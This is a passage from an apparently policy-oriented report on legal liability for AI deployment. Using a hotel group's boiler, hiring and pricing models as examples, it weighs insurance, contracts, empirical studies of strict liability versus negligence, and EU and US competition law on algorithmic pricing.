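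Negligence preserves the incentive to monitor slightly better than strict liability in this situation. A strictly liable company would need at least €7.5 million at stake for monitoring to pay for itself. Under a negligence rule that required monitoring, €6 million would be enough, because monitoring would remove the company's liability rather than just make it less likely.

According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), studies of environmental liability have found strong evidence that firms respond in this way, and in some industries small firms have taken on the risky work. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) identifies the same problem in AI legal services, where providers are often young companies with little money.

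The law could require minimum assets, for example by allowing only companies with at least €7.5 million to connect a model to a boiler. Shavell considers this imprecise because it also excludes small firms whose benefit from the activity exceeds the harm they would cause. Holding the parent group liable for its hotels would be more precise. The parent has more money and can order the monitoring, although suing an additional defendant adds legal costs.

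Compulsory insurance is the other main proposal. Few hotel companies would buy full cover voluntarily, because they would pay to insure €8 million of losses that would never fall on them. If the law made them buy it, a fair premium, excluding the insurer's own costs, would be €100,000 a year without the monitoring and €20,000 with it. The €80,000 discount would exceed the cost of the monitoring.

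Compulsory insurance helps only if the insurer can tell which hotels monitor their tanks properly. If it can't, every hotel pays the same premium and no longer risks even its own €2 million, so the insurance makes the problem worse. Shavell points out that banning liability insurance could then lead to more care.

Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, has called on governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators do. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, describes a limit to the comparison. The United States has about a hundred commercial reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas businesses have built AI into millions of processes. An insurer could plausibly inspect every reactor, but not every business's use of AI, such as a hotel's hiring software.

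### When insurers check the risk and when they only spread it

Voluntary insurance also preserves the incentive if the insurer can observe how much care the firm takes and adjust the premium to match. If every wronged applicant recovered damages, the targeted review would reduce the hotel group's fair premium by €225,000, so the group would keep the review.

If the insurer could not see the review, a fully insured group would cancel it. Insurers usually respond by leaving the policyholder with part of each loss. If the group had to bear 20 per cent of every claim, the review would save it €45,000, slightly more than its €40,000 cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), finds that sharing losses this way reduces expected claims. It also warns that insured users may use agents for higher-stakes tasks,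 which is another instance of the activity-level problem.

Even an insurer that observes care perfectly may discourage testing. Bajtelsmit and Thistle study firms that dislike risk and can learn for free whether their activity is safe or dangerous. Suppose that precautions and insurance together cost a hotel group that has not tested €100,000 a year. A test has an even chance of changing this to €40,000 or €150,000. The average falls to €95,000, but a cautious firm may still prefer the certain €100,000. Insurance makes not testing more attractive because it removes the risk of a large, unexpected award. A chain of forty hotels may care less about the gamble of testing than a single hotel would. Annual renewals also reduce the discouragement, since an insurer can raise the premium after a bad year.

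In 2026, few insurers seem able to inspect how their customers use AI. A 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, cited by CSIS, described insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI" and found that they collect little data on it. Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. According to CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied its history and found that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover, enforced their security requirements inconsistently, and routinely reimbursed ransom payments.

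Some insurers do require checks on the AI they cover. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, sells a policy that pays out if a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, so both sides must measure accuracy. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires certification and quarterly outside evaluations before it will cover an AI agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how insurers could also use system logs to set premiums, much as car insurers use driving data. For claims by employees and job applicants, *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that underwriters now demand documented controls against bias. Whether this reduces bias depends on whether underwriters test the controls as well as read the documentation.

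Many other insurers are preparing to stop covering AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that ordinary business policies covered AI losses until recently because they didn't exclude them, which lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The second excludes only the last of these, and the third applies to injury and damage from products and completed work.

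The standard exclusions define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or "responses". The hotel group and its insurer could easily disagree about whether a boiler setting is a response. A broader form proposed by the insurer W.R. Berkley excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so the group could lose its cover if a claimant merely mentions AI. The head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

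More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and state regulators approved over 80 per cent of the requests. A filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI but does not commit it to doing so, and AIG said it had no current plans to use its own. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. Abraham and Sharkey (2026) write in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that worries about insurability are exaggerated, and they expect dedicated AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Specialist AI policies currently cover at most about $25 million to $50 million per customer. One that AXA XL launched in 2024 does not cover firms that use somebody else's model, as the hotel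 group does.

An insurance exclusion has opposite effects on rich and poor deployers. A hotel group that can pay its own damages now bears the whole loss, so it has more reason to check the model. A hotel company with €2 million of assets still ignores most of the loss. Its victims may go unpaid, and no insurer has a reason to inspect its tank.

CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems, so that insurers can price risks they cannot assess themselves. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, paid for the CSIS paper. Gabriel Weil objects that firms would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks and other issuers did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that licensing and conflict-of-interest rules would make the verifiers more independent.

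Insurance also affects whether strict liability benefits the people it protects. Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argues that the usual case for making commercial suppliers of AI strictly liable overlooks the cost of insuring the same injury twice (*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, 2026). A scalded guest may already have health insurance that covers the treatment. Under strict liability, the hotel also buys insurance for that treatment and adds the premium to its room rates. If the rule prevented 10 cents' worth of injury per night but added 15 cents to the price for duplicate cover, guests would be worse off.

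On this argument, strict liability might reduce injuries, but the reduction may not be worth what it costs. The argument is strongest for bodily injury in places where most people have health insurance. It should be weaker where the health insurer can recover its costs from the hotel's insurer, although that recovery costs money too. It hardly applies to the hiring model, because few people insure themselves against an unfair rejection and the applicants don't pay the room rates.

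### Contracts between developer and deployer

Developers and deployers can also use contracts to shift losses to each other. The UK taskforce expects contracts to be the main way to divide liability in the AI supply chain, according to A&O Shearman. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS describes other model developers' terms as comparable. National Law Review cites a study in which 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their liability.

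Suppose the hotel group pays its software developer €120,000 a year, and a faulty update to the boiler controls could cause a €2 million accident. For €50,000, the developer could run a test that lowers the probability of the accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The test would prevent €80,000 of expected harm. But if the developer's liability is capped at twelve months' fees, the test would reduce its expected liability by only €4,800, so it has little reason to run the test. The group would bear nearly all the loss and cannot test the update before it arrives.

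The same cap does no harm if the hotel group is better placed to prevent the accident. Only the group can fit a mixing valve in its showers, so it should pay for scalds that a valve would have prevented. A sensible contract would therefore make the developer repay the group for losses from faulty updates, and leave the group to bear losses from missing valves or from using the model outside its agreed limits. A promise to repay another party's losses, such as Microsoft's copyright promise, is called an indemnity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer customers similar ones, but CSIS notes that these indemnities do not cover bodily injury or employment discrimination.

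Such a contract may be hard to agree on and harder to enforce. After a scald, each side can blame the other, and an opaque model offers little evidence of who was at fault. Deployers also have weak bargaining power. According to CSIS, even large companies report accepting terms from the few leading model developers that they would refuse from any other supplier.

The law could instead require every developer to keep part of the loss. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* concludes that some liability must stay with the provider, since a fully insured provider with no accountability would spend too little on safety. But sharing the loss weakens each firm's incentive. If the developer and the hotel group each paid half, the €50,000 test would save the developer only €40,000, so the developer would still not run it. Shavell shows that when two firms act independently, splitting one loss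 between them under strict liability cannot give both the full incentive. Negligence can, because if only one firm is careless, it pays for the whole loss.

Some terms leave the loss with a customer who has even less control. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. Customers can prevent these losses by keeping their details private, so the warning may discourage careless use. But once the agent has access, its developer is probably better able than the customer to prevent a wrong payment, and the warning gives the developer no reason to do so. Contracts cannot take away an injured person's claim under the EU's new product liability directive, but the directive does not cover this kind of financial loss.

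### Liability without control

Sometimes the hotel group must pay for a fault it can't correct, because it can't retrain the hiring model and the developer may offer no setting that would help. The group can then pay the damages, switch to another model or stop using one.

If a deployer pays damages but changes nothing, the victims are compensated but the harm continues. In Shavell's model, a lawsuit that makes no one more careful wastes the legal costs. Shavell makes a similar point about vicarious liability, which holds one party responsible for harm that another causes. It makes sense for a contractor who can tell a subcontractor to use a safety device, but little sense for a homeowner when a delivery driver has an accident on the way to the house. A deployer that can set limits on its model resembles the contractor. One that can only accept the model's output is closer to the homeowner,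 although it can choose another supplier.

Switching helps only if the group can find a better model. The group may have no error records for the alternatives, and products from different software firms may share the fault because they rely on the same underlying model. The developer might fix the fault if many liable deployers threatened to leave, but each would first have to know about the fault.

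A firm should stop using a model that does more harm than good. Ranking all 10,000 applications by hand would cost the group €250,000 in recruiters' time. If the group did not know where the model's errors clustered, using the model would cost €400,000 with full review and €500,000 with no review. Assuming that recruiters make no errors, the group should go back to ranking by hand, and strict liability would lead it to do so. A negligence rule might not, if a court found that the group had taken every reasonable precaution. Stopping is even easier for the hot-water plant, because an ordinary thermostat can replace the model.

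Strict liability can lead the group to switch off the model even when the alternative is worse, if the group does not have to pay for the harm the alternative does. Suppose that recruiters working by hand would misjudge 1.2 per cent of applications, doing €600,000 of harm. Including that harm, ranking by hand would cost €850,000, more than twice the cost of using the model with full review. But if the group were strictly liable for the model's errors and not for honest mistakes by its recruiters, it would count only the other €250,000 and switch the model off. Applying strict liability to wrong rankings by people as well would remove this distortion, but it would also make employers pay for every honest misjudgment of a candidate.

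## What happened to precaution when strict liability was imposed elsewhere?

Strict liability for AI is too new to have produced accident statistics, so evidence on how firms respond to it must come from older risks, such as chemical spills, car crashes and faulty implants. Few studies compare strict liability with negligence directly. Most measure what happened after a change in the law made those who caused harm pay more or less for it.

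### Chemical spills in American states

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from hazardous waste in the United States. The 1980 federal law known as Superfund makes polluters strictly liable for cleaning up the most dangerous sites. Most states then passed their own laws for the remaining sites. By 1987, 27 states had chosen strict liability, and by 1995, 40 had. The others made polluters pay only if the state could prove negligence or something worse.

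Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, used these differences to test whether strict liability made firms handle chemicals more carefully. They counted spills of acids, ammonia, chlorine and solvents at fixed sites between 1987 and 1995, using reports to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and adjusted for each state's factories, mines, population density and other features. Spills were generally 30 to 70 per cent more frequent in the states with strict liability. Adjusting for the kinds of industry in each state eliminated the difference for solvents, but not for ammonia and chlorine.

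Among the states with strict liability, those with more small factories (fewer than 20 employees) had more spills, while the number of larger factories usually made no clear difference. A state with average numbers of both would have about 9.5 acid spills a year under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. But the states that chose strict liability had more factories of both sizes, and so more spills.

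States may have adopted strict liability in response to firms' spills, so more spills in those states would not show that it makes firms careless. Suppose the hotel group has ten hotels with old plumbing, each with ten scalds a year, and thirty newer hotels with two each. The group fits alarms in the old hotels, and scalds there fall to six per hotel. Each hotel with alarms would still have three times as many scalds as each hotel without them, even though the alarms had prevented 40 per cent of scalds in the old hotels.

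Comparing each hotel with its own past would solve the problem if the plumbing stayed the same. But if the group fitted the alarms because the pipes were getting worse, scalds might still rise from ten to twelve, though they would have reached twenty without the alarms.

Alberini and Austin tried to correct for this in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999), an early version of a 2002 article. They counted people injured in spills, about 13 per state per year, and estimated the effect of strict liability in several ways.

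| Method | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Compare states, adjusting for industry and other features | More than twice as many |
| Compare each state with its own record in other years | About 40% more |
| Compare states by how likely they were to have strict liability | About half as many |

The last estimate replaced each state's actual law with the probability that the state had strict liability, predicted from its earlier spills and injuries, its industries, its politics and its residents' education. States with more past spills and injuries were more likely to have strict liability.

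This method is reliable only if the features that predict whether a state has the law affect injuries only through the law, which is doubtful here. A state that had many spills last year will probably have many this year under any law, and education levels may be correlated with the kinds of factories a state has. In a separate calculation limited to states with strict liability, injuries fell by about 10 per cent for every five years the law had been in force. This smaller effect is perhaps more believable, but the calculation did not adjust for changes that affected every state in the same year.

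There is fairly strong evidence that states adopted strict liability because of their spills, but much weaker evidence that the law then halved the injuries, since two of the three methods gave results in the opposite direction. Both papers measure only the effect of adding state law to Superfund, which already imposed strict liability for the worst sites in every state.

Strict liability may also have moved dangerous work to firms that couldn't pay for accidents. In the 1999 paper, a 1 per cent increase in the number of small factories is associated with 1.24 per cent more injuries under strict liability, while the number of large factories makes no difference. Under negligence, injuries rise with the number of large factories instead. Alberini and Austin describe a well-known case that predates these laws. In 1973, Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to a small firm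 owned by two former Allied employees. The EPA later fined the small firm $3.8 million, but it was worth only $32 and never paid.

Such transfers may be rarer than the averages suggest. According to the 1998 paper, small factories made up about the same share of all factories under both rules, and the share rose only from 67 to 70 per cent over the period. Small firms might have taken less care because they had little to lose, without any large firm giving them new work. The number of employees is also a poor measure of wealth, since a factory with 15 workers can belong to a rich company.

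The amount firms could expect to pay also seems to have mattered. Among states with strict liability, acid spills were about a fifth less frequent where the law also allowed punitive damages against uncooperative firms, and less frequent by a similar amount where it required firms to compensate victims. Alberini and Austin found no such effects in states that relied on negligence.

### When parent companies no longer had to pay

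A court decision that reduced liability provides a cleaner test, because it changed the law in some regions that had not chosen the change. Before 1998, federal courts in about half of the cases studied could make a parent company pay to clean up an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely had the power to control it. Courts elsewhere required much more, such as proof that the parent had used the subsidiary to commit fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court set a narrow rule for the whole country, under which a parent would pay only if it had abused the corporate form or had itself run the polluting facility.

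Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent where parent companies had gained protection from liability. The estimate covers waste released into the ground in the five years after the decision, compared with plants in regions where the narrow rule already applied. The sample included 6,953 parent companies.

The plants polluted more because they took 15 to 17 per cent fewer steps to reduce pollution from the production process, such as modifying equipment, not because they produced more. Akey and Appel found no change in "good operating practices", a category that includes maintenance schedules, procedures and record keeping. That category is too broad to measure defensive documentation, but the pattern suggests that liability may most affect expensive physical precautions.

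The increase was concentrated in subsidiaries that were already less solvent, as one would expect, because a parent's liability matters only when its subsidiary cannot pay. It happened even though a separate federal law regulated waste at operating plants, so liability had some effect beyond that of regulation. The main weakness of this evidence is that plants report their own emissions, though an EPA audit found that their figures were within 3 per cent of its surveyors' estimates in most industries. The figures also include waste that plants put into landfills on purpose, so they aren't a count of accidents.

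Akey and Appel's result supports making a hotel group liable for hotels it owns through separate companies, since the group otherwise has little financial reason to order better monitoring of the hotels' water tanks.

Large firms seem to keep their most polluting work in subsidiaries. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* describes research on 7,400 businesses in the 67 largest American chemical groups. But a firm can have many reasons for creating a subsidiary, so the location of the pollution doesn't by itself show that liability was one of them.

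### Drivers and employers

"No-fault" car insurance reduces what a careless driver has to pay, although its name suggests strict liability. Each driver's own insurer covers that driver's injuries, whoever caused the crash, and the law restricts lawsuits against the person at fault. Sixteen American states had adopted such a system by 1975.

Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, compared states between 1970 and 1998 and estimated that limiting lawsuits raised traffic deaths by about 6 per cent, which would be 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year across the whole country. Most states that limited lawsuits made insurance compulsory at the same time, so earlier studies had mixed the two effects. Cohen and Dehejia separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that had only compulsory insurance.

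Insurance seems to have had a separate effect on road deaths. Deaths rose by about 2 per cent for each percentage point by which compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers. *On the Road Again*, which studies 1982 to 2006, similarly found more deaths in states that raised the minimum amount of cover. These results fit the theory that insured parties take less care when the insurer cannot observe their behaviour.

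But the effect of no-fault insurance is uncertain. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the few years around each change in the law, their estimate was smaller and they could not distinguish it from zero. Of the earlier studies they cite, some found more deaths, one found fewer, and two found no significant effect.

Drivers already have a strong reason to be careful because they can die in their own crashes, so it would be striking if liability also changed how they drive. A hotel manager does not use the guests' showers and may depend more on a financial incentive. However, these states removed liability for negligence, so the study supports liability in general rather than strict liability in particular.

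Workers' compensation is closer to strict liability. Employers, usually through an insurer, pay set benefits for injuries at work regardless of fault, and in return workers give up most rights to sue. Most American states replaced negligence with this system in the 1910s. In a 1976 article, the economist James Chelius found that deaths from machinery accidents fell after the change. But Price Fishback, an economic historian, found in 1987 that fatal accidents in coal mines rose.

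Fishback attributed this to miners working largely out of sight of their supervisors. Mine owners now had to pay for more accidents but could do little to prevent them, while better benefits reduced what an accident cost the miner. Later research by Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi credited workers' compensation with a substantial reduction in deaths at work. Together, these studies suggest that strict liability reduces accidents when the party that pays can control the risk. A hotel group can usually control its boiler room but has much less control over how a licensed model ranks applicants.

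### Suppliers that left and products that improved

Firms can also respond to liability by giving up an activity. In the 1980s, large chemical companies such as DuPont sold small quantities of plastics and silicone to makers of medical implants, and warned them that suppliers were not responsible for testing the finished devices. When Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, many patients sued DuPont instead. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar claims.

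Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, found that patents for other implants, such as heart valves and replacement joints, fell by 36 per cent after 1990 relative to patents for non-implant medical devices, as more and more suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Patents for the plastics themselves did not fall, because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

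Patients might also have lost interest in implants after the scandals, which would have discouraged research even without supply problems. To test this, Galasso and Luo compared American implant makers with foreign ones, which faced similar demand but had better access to foreign suppliers. Patenting by the American makers still fell more.

In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Patenting recovered gradually over the next four to five years, although Galasso and Luo treat this finding only as an illustration. They estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but this figure leaves out any benefit from having fewer dangerous implants, and patent data don't measure patient safety.

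The same thing could happen to an AI model. In the earlier example, a faulty update to the boiler controls had a 5 per cent chance of causing a €2 million accident, and a €50,000 test would reduce this to 1 per cent. Suppose €30,000 of the software developer's €120,000 annual fee is for controlling the boilers. If the developer were strictly liable, it would expect to pay €70,000 a year for the test and the remaining accidents. Unless it could raise the fee or spread the cost of the test over other customers, it would stop supplying boiler controls but keep selling the rest of the service.

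Whether a supplier's withdrawal would be a loss depends on the alternatives. An ordinary thermostat can replace the hotel's model, while a patient who needs a heart valve may have no substitute. Galasso and Luo say such withdrawals could occur in AI, especially if harm is hard to predict and many of the firms that build on a large supplier's product are small enough to go bankrupt.

Greater liability does not usually lead firms to withdraw, however. Galasso and Luo cite two large studies that found more innovation, on average, where liability was greater. In one, from 1993, firms that paid more for liability insurance also spent more on research. In the other, their own earlier work, patents for medical devices declined in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, perhaps because doctors had less need for safer equipment.

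Lawsuits against the makers of a product also seem to have milder effects than the implant crisis did. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. A firm was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device of the same kind while it was a defendant in a large group of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon after the litigation ended, and there was no similar fall in the firm's patents or its applications for other kinds of device.

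The devices that firms introduced during and after litigation were also safer, judging by reports of deaths and injuries. This is some of the best evidence that lawsuits can lead firms to improve a complicated product whose dangers they did not fully understand at launch. It is not conclusive, because lawsuits may also change how often hospitals and manufacturers report injuries.

Galasso and Luo point to two details of the law that could matter for AI, one of which is whether reports of harm are public. American regulators usually publish reports of harm from medical devices, but for two decades they kept some of the reports on 100 kinds of device in an undisclosed database. Whether the reports were public substantially affected the likelihood of litigation. Rejected job applicants have no comparable record to search, so a public register of hiring errors might do more than a stricter rule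 to strengthen firms' incentive to oversee their models.

A redesign can be used as evidence that the original product was defective, though American states differ on when courts may hear such evidence. Lawyers therefore advise firms to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit. A hotel group that learns from an applicant's claim that its model misjudges foreign qualifications might put off correcting the rankings until the case is over.

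### What people do in experiments

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of states choosing their own laws, because the researcher assigns the rule. *Relative performance of liability rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2014) compared no liability, strict liability and negligence. Participants played firms that could spend money to make an accident less likely. An accident would hurt a third party, whom the firm could not always afford to compensate.

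Both liability rules led to more spending on safety than no liability did, and worked equally well, as the theory predicts. But people took far more care without liability than a purely selfish person would, so liability added much less than predicted. Angelova and colleagues also found that a firm's ability to compensate victims made no difference to its spending on safety, as predicted for their experiment. But in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, Jacob, Lambert and Garcia studied two firms that caused harm together, and found that participants invested too little when they could not pay their full share.

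*Laws and Norms* (Deffains, Espinosa and Fluet, 2019) examined whether liability can work when it is weakly enforced. Participants chose between actions that benefited themselves but could hurt strangers. In some versions, enforcement was too weak to make a selfish person obey the law. *Laws and Norms* reports that liability still strengthened people's concern for others, and that strict liability appeared to do so more than negligence. If that holds outside the laboratory, a hotel group might review its rankings somewhat more carefully than its expected legal bill would justify.

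Who receives the money may also affect how much care people take. In *Fines versus Damages*, Baumann, Friehe and Langenbach (2024) kept the payment after an accident the same and varied whether it was a fine or compensation. People took less care when they faced a fine whose proceeds went to a good cause. Perhaps the fine seemed to make up for the accident, even though the victim received nothing. Deployers might therefore take less care if regulators fine them for carelessness than if courts award the same sum to the people harmed.

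These experiments show how people respond to a rule better than they predict how much a company will spend. The participants already knew that spending money would reduce the risk, but the hotel group first has to find out which precaution works. Participants also paid for their own decisions, whereas in a hotel group a manager decides, the shareholders pay, and the manager may never meet the applicant who lost the job.

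### Is product liability worth its cost?

Even if liability makes products safer, other pressures might have done so at lower cost. In 2010, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that its benefits may not justify its costs for many widely sold products. Customers avoid a manufacturer after news of a dangerous defect, regulators set safety standards, and many injured people already have insurance. Legal costs take up a large part of what defendants pay. The paper cited studies of small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine that found no clear effect of litigation on accident rates.

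John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same year with *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They thought a few studies of particular products were too little evidence for abandoning such an important part of the law, and they had less confidence that markets and regulators would catch dangerous products. They also objected to judging product liability only by its costs and benefits. In their view, it lets injured people hold the seller accountable for a wrong, which neither a fall in sales nor a fine can do.

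The disagreement about accountability is partly moral, and accident statistics can't settle that part. On safety, the field studies seem to support Polinsky and Shavell's distinction between products that face strong market pressure and those that don't. Akey and Appel found that liability clearly affected ground pollution, whose victims are mostly neighbours rather than customers and so can't make a chemical plant safer by buying less from it.

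For the hotel group, the argument against liability is therefore strongest for scalds, because a burnt guest can post a review and safety rules for hot water existed long before AI. The argument is weaker for legionella, because guests may fall ill after they get home and never suspect the hotel. It is weakest for hiring, where the people harmed are not customers and seldom know that anything went wrong. But product liability law hardly covers such harm, so the dispute is mainly about the uses of a model where liability is least needed.

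### How much carries over to opaque models

The studies are most useful as a guide to AI where the circumstances are similar. Four features seem especially important: whether the firm understood the hazard, whether it knew a precaution that worked, whether victims could trace the harm, and whether the defendant could pay. The table compares the main field studies and the hotel group on these features.

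| Setting | Hazard understood? | Precaution known? | Harm traceable? | Defendant able to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical spills | Mostly | Mostly | Usually | Often not, if small |
| Pollution by subsidiaries | Mostly | Yes | Often | Often not without the parent |
| Car crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often only with insurance |
| Medical implants | Not at first | Not by the supplier | Yes, after failure | The supplier, but not the bankrupt maker |
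| Hot water at the hotel | Yes | Yes | Scalds yes, legionella often not | Depends on which company is liable |
| Hiring at the hotel | Only after testing | Partly | Seldom | Usually |
| Room rates at the hotel | Poorly | Partly | Seldom | Usually |

The evidence applies best to the hot-water plant. An engineer can choose a mixing valve or an alarm without understanding the model, much as a chemical company can replace a leaking pipe without knowing when it would burst. If the liable company has enough money, strict liability should lead to some extra precautions. The increase may be modest, since Akey and Appel measured changes of 5 to 9 per cent in emissions and 15 to 17 per cent in abatement.

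Hiring is hard to compare with any of these settings. The chemical plants mostly had to decide whether to pay for precautions they already knew about. The hotel group must first find out which applicants its model misjudges, and none of the studies directly measured whether strict liability leads a firm to investigate in this way. The medical device lawsuits are the closest comparison, but the patients in those cases had already suffered visible injuries, and anyone could read about many of them in a public database.

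The implant crisis suggests that firms may also respond to liability by withdrawing. Suppliers that could not predict how much harm they would have to pay for left the market rather than investigate every device that used their materials. A developer that could not predict its liability for hiring errors might likewise forbid customers to use its model for hiring, and a liable hotel group might go back to ranking applicants by hand. Either decision would help applicants only if human recruiters do less harm than the model.

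These studies provide very little guidance on room rates, because a hotel group that overcharges its guests keeps the extra money. Chemical companies and drivers have some reason to be careful even if nobody sues, since a company loses materials in a spill and a driver can be hurt in a crash.

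## Does competition law hold firms responsible for what their pricing models do?

High room rates do not ordinarily break competition law by themselves, even if the hotel group's model keeps rates at €220 when competition would have lowered them to €180. An authority seldom has to prove intent, but it must usually show that competitors coordinated or that a firm abused a dominant position.

### What the EU treaty prohibits, and when a firm pays a fine

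Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" that have the "object or effect" of restricting competition. An agreement that nobody designed to raise prices can therefore be unlawful because of its effect, unless it qualifies for an exemption. But an effect on prices is not enough without an agreement, decision or concerted practice. Competitors can engage in a concerted practice without reaching an agreement, by knowingly cooperating instead of competing, but this still requires some contact between them. If the group's model learns from rival hotels' published rates that undercutting them doesn't increase profits, there has been no contact, and Article 101 ordinarily doesn't apply.

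Shared software can provide the contact between competitors that a concerted practice requires. In the Eturas case, the administrator of an online booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message announcing a 3 per cent cap on discounts. The EU Court of Justice held in 2016 that a court could presume that agencies that knew about the message had taken part in a concerted practice. An agency could rebut this by showing that it had publicly objected, reported the cap to the authorities or systematically given larger discounts. A hotel group therefore takes a legal risk if it learns that the developer of its pricing software is aligning room rates among the hotels that use it and does nothing.

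Article 102 prohibits a firm from abusing a dominant position. The European Commission adopted its first guidelines on abuses that exclude competitors on 3 September 2026 and later withdrew its 2009 guidance (*Application of Article 102 TFEU*, 2026). The Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) describe abuse as an objective concept, so an authority does not have to show that the firm intended to distort competition. Intent can still count as evidence, and it is a condition for one form of predatory pricing, in which a firm charges very low prices to drive out rivals. The authority must show that the conduct departed from normal competition and was capable of excluding competitors, but it can act before any competitor has left the market.

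Under Regulation 1/2003, which governs how the Commission enforces both articles, the Commission can fine a firm only if the firm committed the infringement "intentionally or negligently". The Commission doesn't have to prove either to order a firm to end an infringement. A fine cannot exceed 10 per cent of the firm's total turnover in the previous business year.

The Court of Justice has made this condition fairly easy to meet. In its 2013 Schenker judgment, it held that a firm meets the condition if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was anti-competitive, even if it did not know that the conduct was illegal. It is less clear how this applies to a firm that does not know what its pricing model has learned. The hotel group could say it was unaware, and the Commission could reply that anyone who lets an opaque model set thousands of prices a week ought to check them. If courts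 accepted that argument from the group, the group could avoid a fine by not testing the model. Once a test or a complaint revealed the problem, the group could no longer claim it was unaware.

### When several hotels are dominant together

A chain of forty hotels is unlikely to dominate a large city by itself, but several hotel companies could do so together. The European Commission calls this collective dominance. It can arise without an agreement, through tacit coordination, in which firms keep prices high by watching and responding to each other. The Commission notes that authorities have rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination, but says the increasing use of algorithms "may lead to more findings" of collective dominance.

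To prove it, an authority must show that the hotels could arrive at a common approach to prices. Reaching one used to be hard for hotels that differed in size, costs and quality, but the Commission thinks that algorithms from platforms or other third parties may make it easier. The authority must also show that each hotel can see whether the others are keeping to the approach. Booking websites already publish most room rates, and AI could help a hotel interpret them.

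The hotels must also have a reason not to undercut each other. The authority doesn't have to find a threat or a price war, because the prospect of returning to normal competition may be enough to deter them. Finally, outsiders must be unable to disrupt the arrangement. If travellers could easily rent a flat, or a large corporate customer could move its bookings elsewhere, coordination would probably fail.

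Proving all of this would show only that the hotels were dominant, which is lawful. The authority would still have to prove an abuse, most obviously that the hotels charged guests excessive prices. The guidelines cover only the exclusion of competitors, although the Commission says that its principles for assessing dominance also apply to excessive prices. The guidelines do not bind the courts, either. Authorities might be able to use collective dominance against firms whose pricing models coordinate without an agreement, but so far they have little experience of doing so.

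### Two American lawsuits over the same hotel software

In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two groups of hotel guests have sued under it over pricing software from Cendyn, with different results.

In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of hotels on the Las Vegas Strip sued over the hotels' use of pricing software. A federal court in Nevada dismissed the case in 2024 because the guests had not plausibly alleged an agreement between the hotels. On appeal, they dropped the claim that the hotels had conspired with each other and argued instead that the hotels' licences for the software restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument in 2025 because each hotel had bought a tool that recommended prices and remained free to ignore its recommendations. The Supreme Court declined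 to hear the case in April 2026.

The second case concerns casino-hotels in Atlantic City. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, allowed the guests' claim to proceed. The guests allege that each hotel continuously sent its confidential prices and occupancy to Cendyn, whose software used all of this data to recommend rates to each hotel. They also allege that the hotels accepted the recommendations 90 per cent of the time, that managers needed special permission to depart from one, and that Cendyn scored each hotel on how often it departed from them.

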